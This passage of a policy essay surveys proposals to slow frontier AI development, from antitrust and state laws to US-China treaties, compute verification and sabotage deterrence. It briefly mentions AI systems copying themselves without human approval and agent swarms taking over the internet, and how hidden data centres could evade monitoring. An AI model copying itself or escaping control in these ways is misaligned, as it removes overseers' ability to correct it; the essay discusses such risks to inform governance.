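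The companies can reply that several people saying they favour a slower pace doesn't amount to an agreement to slow down. But this reply gets weaker as their promises become more specific, and coordinating a slower pace requires specific promises. Having safety as a motive may not help much either. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it said, low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that the society couldn't defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

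Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies can discuss safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that safety work doesn't need to wait for one. Both may be right about different kinds of work, since companies can probably share incident reports and test methods without much legal risk, but a joint decision to delay their next models looks much more like a cartel. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' answers in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

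A law would avoid most of the antitrust problem. If Congress imposed the same waiting period on every developer, developers would not need to make an agreement with each other. Courts also generally protect companies that jointly ask lawmakers for a rule, even one that would reduce competition. The antitrust objection therefore favors legislation over private deals, but gives little reason to reject pacing itself.

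### Regulatory capture and the liability alternative

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, objects to legislation as well. He called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes its regulation to suit itself, for instance by supporting rules too expensive for new competitors to follow.

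Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was winning the race and preparing to go public. But the five measures would affect the leader differently. A waiting period that binds everyone equally would tend to keep the leader ahead. Testing costs weigh most on smaller companies, although the plan exempts those far from the frontier. A capability threshold puts the leader at a disadvantage, because it reaches the threshold first and has to stop there while the others catch up. Anthropic would have little reason to propose a threshold if it wanted only to protect its position.

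*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks had already raised another objection in September, when he told the companies that they should slow down if they wanted to, without asking for anything in return. He thinks AI should be governed by product liability, under which companies pay for the damage their products cause, rather than by a system of government approval.

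Amodei objects to slowing down alone because it "takes the defection of one company" to endanger everyone, Stanton reports. The careful companies would fall behind and the public would still be at risk. He wants to keep the existing liability rules and add regulation to them. Mowshowitz agrees that liability isn't enough on its own. It works well for harm that a company can afford to pay for, but a company whose AI caused a catastrophe would go bankrupt long before it had compensated the victims, so the law can't make the company bear the full cost in advance.

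By early December Sacks was arguing with most of the industry's leaders. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded on the same day for strict limits. According to AIAIAI.FYI, OpenAI's leaders want labs to prove that their safety measures work before they build smarter systems. Support from Anthropic's rivals makes it less likely that the plan serves only Anthropic, but it doesn't rule out regulatory capture, since the largest companies could share an interest in keeping smaller ones out.

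### Developers and models outside the rules

Unlike a voluntary accord, a national law can bind every developer in the country, but it wouldn't bind foreign developers. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China's. If Chinese developers kept going at full speed, a complete American pause of that length would erase the lead.

Lifland and colleagues expect that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would too, because they would have less to copy. Chinese companies train some of their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation, and could also steal American algorithms. Amodei would add tighter export controls on chips and better security. The less Chinese developers rely on American work, the less this would slow them, and the more the United States needs an agreement with China.

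Open-weight models pose a separate problem because rules on use mostly can't reach them after release. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can use it for AI research the same day, so a 90-day wait would have no effect unless the developer also withheld the weights for 90 days. Evaluators can't track the copies either. Rules on training can still reach these models, because someone has to train them first, and frontier training takes a great deal of computing power. Pacing would therefore work better on new open-weight models than on existing ones, and lawmakers would have to apply the limits before release.

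### Who should set the pace

Even an effective limit would leave open the question of who has the right to set it. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but doesn't want the people who run the companies to decide how fast to develop AI. The companies also have a conflict of interest in deciding how much risk the public should accept in return for their products.

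The political theorist Hélène Landemore has proposed a citizens' assembly in an essay for the magazine *Noema*. Organisers choose ordinary people by lot, somewhat like a jury, to hear evidence from experts, discuss it and make recommendations. Its members would not own shares in an AI company or be seeking election. They would also be well placed to judge how much danger is worth accepting for how much benefit, which auditors can't do.

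Citizens' assemblies would be less suited to deciding whether a particular model was safe enough, since that takes technical knowledge and may have to be done quickly. Ireland's best-known assembly considered abortion law from November 2016 to April 2017, and the referendum followed in May 2018. AI companies might train several generations of models in that time. An assembly could instead set the acceptable level of risk and leave a regulator to apply it, much as Lifland and colleagues' fourth option separates the limit from the assessors. A legislature would still have to give the assembly's decision legal force.

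Amodei also says that society must have a say, and argues that pacing would give people more time to deliberate. The slowdown would then begin before the public had decided on it. This may be unavoidable in an emergency, but it is easier to defend if the first limits are temporary.

### What binds developers so far

In the United States, the only binding rules written for frontier developers are state laws, and none of them limits how fast a company may develop AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' article *New York RAISE Act*. They will have 72 hours to report an incident. An Illinois law that takes effect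 the same day will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

These laws apply equally to competitors, so a company that obeys them loses little ground to the others. They also make it harder for a company to abandon its framework quietly. But the fine for a first violation in New York is at most $1 million, which is no more than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law covers. That would do little to deter a developer that expected to win the race by breaking the law. Publicity and later lawsuits would be a stronger deterrent.

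Congress could go further. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December article in Transformer, compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which fits Amodei's view that a federal law should be a floor. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. That wouldn't by itself stop a company from using an unreleased model to build the next one, the danger Amodei's speed limit addresses. Only the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also place government evaluators inside companies, whether or not the companies invited them.

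Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority. Stanton quotes two scholars on what will follow. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the Trump administration to veto whatever Democrats pass, and thinks a bipartisan approach is possible but unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may cooperate because voters showed in the midterm elections that they were unhappy about AI.

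Timing is a problem even if a bill passes. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so a law signed in January 2027 would have little effect before the middle of 2028. In September 2026 Amodei feared that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. If he is even roughly right, developers will have to rely during that period on voluntary waits, their evaluators' reports and an accord that nobody can enforce.

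## Agreements between states and the problem of verification

Since national laws can't bind foreign developers, slowing AI worldwide would require an agreement between states, above all the United States and China. Each would need a way to check that the other was complying.

### Four kinds of agreement

Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, so one simple rule is to cap that number. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains an early draft of such a rule, with principles taken from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a much fuller draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence.

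*AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, sets out "Plan A", in which the United States and China keep developing AI but at an agreed speed. Other proposals would merge frontier development into one international project, like the one Hendrycks and colleagues modelled on CERN. Red lines are the narrowest option because they forbid only a few dangerous acts.

| | Trigger | Limit | Inspector | Penalty |
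|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | A training run above 10²² operations | No run above 10²⁴, and no research towards superintelligence | American and Chinese inspectors and a technical body | Sanctions, then sabotage or military action |
| Plan A | A model that would pass a shared ceiling on capability | The ceiling, which both countries raise together | Each country's auditors, in the other's data centres | The rival destroys computers built since the deal |
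| Joint project | A training run of frontier size | No frontier training outside the project | The member states | Differs between proposals |
| Red lines | A specific act, such as an AI copying itself without approval | That act only | Often unspecified | Often unspecified |

The treaty would reduce competitive pressure by making the race illegal, and Plan A would do it by forcing competitors to stay level. A joint project would do it by leaving only one developer, but such a project is hard to arrange when one side is ahead. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it would have had to give up its own programme while the Americans still had their bombs. China might see a joint AI project the same way.

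Red lines would allow competition to continue but prohibit some ways of competing. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Such a rule would keep AI reproduction under human control, as both Boudry and his opponents want. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026.

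### A treaty against large training runs

Scher and colleagues would put the United States and China in charge, through a council that acts only when both agree. A company that wanted to train a model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to open its code and data to inspection. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would then have to approve the run in writing. Developers already exceed the upper limit. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models, but developers could hardly train better ones.

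To make secret training difficult, the treaty would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, in one cluster outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But they would pass 10²² in about a week, so someone could easily break the lower limit unnoticed.

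Under the draft, a country that suspected a secret site could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours. However, the council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own site. This is a serious weakness, which the Chemical Weapons Convention avoids by letting a challenge inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its executive council vote to stop it. The draft partly makes up for the weakness by letting each country use its own intelligence services and by offering asylum to whistleblowers.

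The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that it would mean giving up many benefits of AI, ending the American lead and risking leaks of secrets. They also accept that the political will for it doesn't exist. They still think it is worthwhile, because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. They want the rest of the world to join, because they estimate that if only the United States and China paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps two years.

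### Plan A

Plan A, as described in *A short summary of AI 2040*, also begins with a pause. Both countries declare their computing infrastructure and stop new training runs while they negotiate. Training then resumes in monitored data centres, and the two governments raise the limit on capability at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they hold the limit at roughly the level of the most gifted humans and use AI systems at that level to work out how to make superintelligence safe. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

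Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba would still train and sell their own models. They would compete on price and service, so selection among AI systems would continue below the capability ceiling, but nobody could win by reaching a new level first. If the deal collapsed, each country could destroy the computers the other had built since the deal began. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* mentions kill switches controlled by the rival as one way to do this.

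The AI Futures Project doubts that a permanent pause would last. An agreement with a 5% chance of collapsing each year would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only a 21% chance of lasting thirty. Scher and colleagues think ten years may not be enough to make superintelligence safe. The choice between the two plans therefore depends on whether the agreement is likely to last until the safety problem is solved.

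Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the plan, argues that China might sign because its leaders also worry about losing control of AI, and because an enforced tie would favour them while they are behind. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that the same terms would make the deal unacceptable in Washington, since China would get access to algorithms and time to catch up. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look like containment to Beijing. This objection is harder to answer than the technical ones because inspectors can't settle which country should be ahead.

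Lifland and colleagues, who work on the same project, have since suggested that it may be better to start with domestic limits and expand them into an international agreement. That would show China that the United States was willing to bear some of the burden, though it would also give China less reason to offer anything in return.

### What inspectors can count and check

Inspectors would start with chips. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, explains that computing power is measurable and that only a few companies have enough of it to develop frontier AI. States can already verify, or soon could, how much computing power a country has, roughly where it is and how much of it goes to training. Only a handful of factories make advanced AI chips, so auditors there could record every new chip. To find existing chips, inspectors would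 combine sales records with electricity use, satellite images and tips from insiders. The AI Futures Project expects that inspectors could find 98.5% of these chips.

A chip could help prove its location by answering a signal from a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 5 milliseconds can't be more than 500 kilometres from the server. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key that identifies the chip and puts the key in another machine.

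Knowing where the chips are doesn't reveal what they are doing. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a way to check this on site:

1. Devices attached to the network cables record the data that passes through and store a digital fingerprint of it, which the owner can't change afterwards.
2. Inspectors choose some of these records at random.
3. The owner supplies the model and the inputs behind them, and a computer with no outside connection repeats the work.
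4. If the result doesn't match the fingerprint, the inspectors know that the owner's account is false or incomplete.

Random sampling reduces the number of records inspectors need to check. If the owner has lied about 1% of the records, inspectors who check 300 have a 95% chance of catching at least one lie, however large the data centre is. If the owner has lied about only 0.1%, they need to check about 3,000 for the same chance.

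*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a 2026 post about the same approach, warns that checking totals, such as the number of operations that went into a model, isn't enough. An owner could stay within the permitted total and still train something forbidden.

None of this is ready yet. According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring technology should take one or two years. Inspectors would also want to clear the memory of a rack of chips so that nobody could hide a model there. In an early test by the hardware firm Amodo Design, this apparently took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes uncleared. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would have to stay on site, or owners would have to switch off their chips, until remote monitoring matures.

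### When better algorithms replace chips

Counting chips is less useful if developers need fewer of them. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, wrote on 4 December that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in what models can do (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). His colleague Sam McCandlish added that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, often far fewer, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026).

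California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, so most of this year's Claude models seem to fall outside the definition. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations would still cover many of them, but it would become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of capability falls threefold every year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations could match one of today's 10²⁶ runs in a little over four years. With a sixfold annual fall, it would take about two and a half years. The cluster limit would also have to shrink, from 16 H100s to less than one after three years.

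In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the announcement "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied that it concerned most of the models and not necessarily the strongest. He guessed that Claude Fable 5 had taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that an equally good model would still take 10²⁶ with methods three times as efficient. He is right that an agreement can work as long as dangerous abilities need more computing power than a hidden site has.

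Hidden sites could have a lot of computing power. If a country with the equivalent of two million H100s concealed 1.5% of them, those 30,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in 14 weeks at 40% of full speed. They would draw about 40 megawatts, much less than a large aluminium smelter. The AI Futures Project had estimated that a hidden project of this relative size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A third user naturally concluded from the news that Plan A's slowdown can't last as long as the plan assumed.

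However, one training run isn't a research programme. Researchers find better algorithms by testing many ideas, and the tests need chips. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

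Cutting the computing power used for research to a tenth would slow progress to about 35% of its former speed. To make up for this, a developer would need 6.6 times as much labour, which AI agents might supply. But agents also run on chips, so a limit covering both experiments and agents would be hard to get around.

Some improvements also help mainly large projects. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a made-up example in which one technique makes training 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵ operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰. A small hidden site would gain little from stealing such a technique.

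### Banning research or publishing it

Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Inspectors would track people because they can't count ideas. They could interview the around 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies and check where they work. A large secret team would probably attract attention, but Scher and colleagues admit that a handful of people with ordinary computers might not.

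Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach. It would make developers publish what they do in frontier training, so that outsiders could spot dangerous practices and nobody could keep a secret lead. But a hidden site could use the published methods too. In a LessWrong discussion of the plan, one critic wanted to restrict the spread of new AI research and station American and Chinese officials in each other's labs. A commenter replied that both governments would then know about any very efficient algorithm and could secretly run it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, was open to stricter controls but worried that limiting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

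A recent case suggests that companies will resist openness. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers. An American company that won't show such evidence to its American competitors is unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors.

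Another possibility is to limit a measure of the model itself. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each lab would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss falls whether a developer uses more chips or better algorithms, so this limit would cover improvements that a cap on operations doesn't. But Kaplan notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A lab could therefore stay above the agreed loss and still make its models much more capable. Rivals would also have to test their models on the same text to compare losses.

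### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) offer an alternative that doesn't require trust or a treaty. They expect that if one state tried to dominate through AI, its rivals would disable the project. The rivals might start by spying on it, then secretly corrupt its training runs, and finally bomb its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already describes the position of the major powers.

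If the threat is credible, racing for dominance becomes pointless, which would relieve some of the pressure on governments. The threat would do little to reduce the ordinary competition between companies that Hendrycks described in 2023, because no state would attack a rival over a commercial product such as a ruthless AI sales agent.

The main difficulty is knowing when to strike. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack that nobody could miss, but sabotage has to come before the danger is obvious, when a rival's project may look like any other. Suppose one large project in 20 is a real bid for dominance, and spies recognise 90% of the real bids but also wrongly flag 10% of the harmless projects. About two-thirds of the projects they flagged would then be harmless, and a government that acted on every alarm would attack them all. David Abecassis, who also worked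 on MIRI's draft treaty, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the proposal needs changes before it meets the conditions for deterrence.

Sabotage may also fail, or gain only a few months if the developer has copies of its work elsewhere. A state that expects an attack has a reason to bury or scatter its data centres, and more efficient algorithms would make that easier. It might also retaliate if attacked. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that states make the steps of escalation clear in advance and build data centres away from cities. This would reduce the danger but not remove it.

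Deterrence and inspection can work together. If inspections cut the false alarm rate in the example from 10% to 1%, more than four fifths of the alarms would be correct. The draft treaty also allows sabotage and military strikes as a last resort, but a country would normally first demand an explanation, and the accused country would have five days to give one.

### Nuclear, biological and chemical precedents

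States have accepted severe limits on weapons before. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the leading naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under a 1987 treaty, and each sent inspectors to monitor the other. By 2023 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed every stockpile they had declared.

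States found it easiest to cheat on agreements that had no inspections. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its germ weapons programme after signing it. Inspectors who see only declared sites can also miss a great deal. Iraq worked on a nuclear bomb in the 1980s while international inspectors visited its declared facilities, and the extent of the programme became known only after the 1991 Gulf War. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, but international investigators held its government responsible for a sarin attack in 2017.

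Inspection powers written into a treaty may also go unused. In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no country requested a challenge inspection. And detecting a violation doesn't guarantee that it will stop. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, after a dispute over its secret nuclear work, and tested a bomb three years later.

Some agreements fail even though inspection works. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping its main commitments. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation. An AI agreement could end the same way after a crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories. Scher and colleagues hope Taiwan could accept inspections without joining the agreement, as it already does for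 its nuclear facilities.

Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, come from a few expensive plants that inspectors can watch. Algorithms are harder to monitor because a small group can develop one in an ordinary building and anyone can copy it, as with the recipe for a biological weapon. Limits on AI would also need revision far more often than limits on nuclear material, because AI, unlike uranium, becomes three times as potent every year.

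### Summits and the United Nations

At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, the United States, China and 26 other countries acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, but they didn't agree on any limits. The United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration from the Paris summit in February 2025. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is legally binding, but it exempts national defence.

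In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue on AI governance, but neither can inspect a data centre or penalise anyone. The next month Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. China, however, had proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation that July, possibly based in Shanghai. A strong UN inspectorate is therefore unlikely for now, and any agreement would have to start between the United States and China, the two leading powers.

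### Talks between the United States and China

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing.

When the American companies called for a slowdown in September, China accused them of "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's feature *Pacing the Frontier*. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. Amodei's essay had made the call easier to criticise, because it asked for coordination but also warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". A slowdown combined with the tighter chip export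 controls that Amodei wants could easily look like a plan to preserve the American lead. Trump rejected a slowdown to protect that lead, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "I want to keep it that way".

Trump and Xi met again in Washington on 25 September. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. But according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026), they agreed only to continue talking and to discuss such a channel. Xi called for AI to remain "under human control", while Trump said he would leave regulation "exactly where it is". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super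 intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

At their third summit of the year, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that they discussed superintelligence without defining it, and that the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports just before the meeting. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), the two leaders also agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how this would work.

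The promise about military decisions is a red line with no known inspector or penalty. It would also be very hard to verify, because a general who approves every target an AI suggests looks much like one who considers each target first. The incident channel is more modest but may be more useful. It could keep either side from mistaking an accident for an attack, and it doesn't require them to agree on who should lead. Scher and colleagues also describe a staged version of their treaty that starts with transparency and confidence-building measures. A natural next step would be for each country to declare its largest data centres, which the other can probably already see in satellite images.
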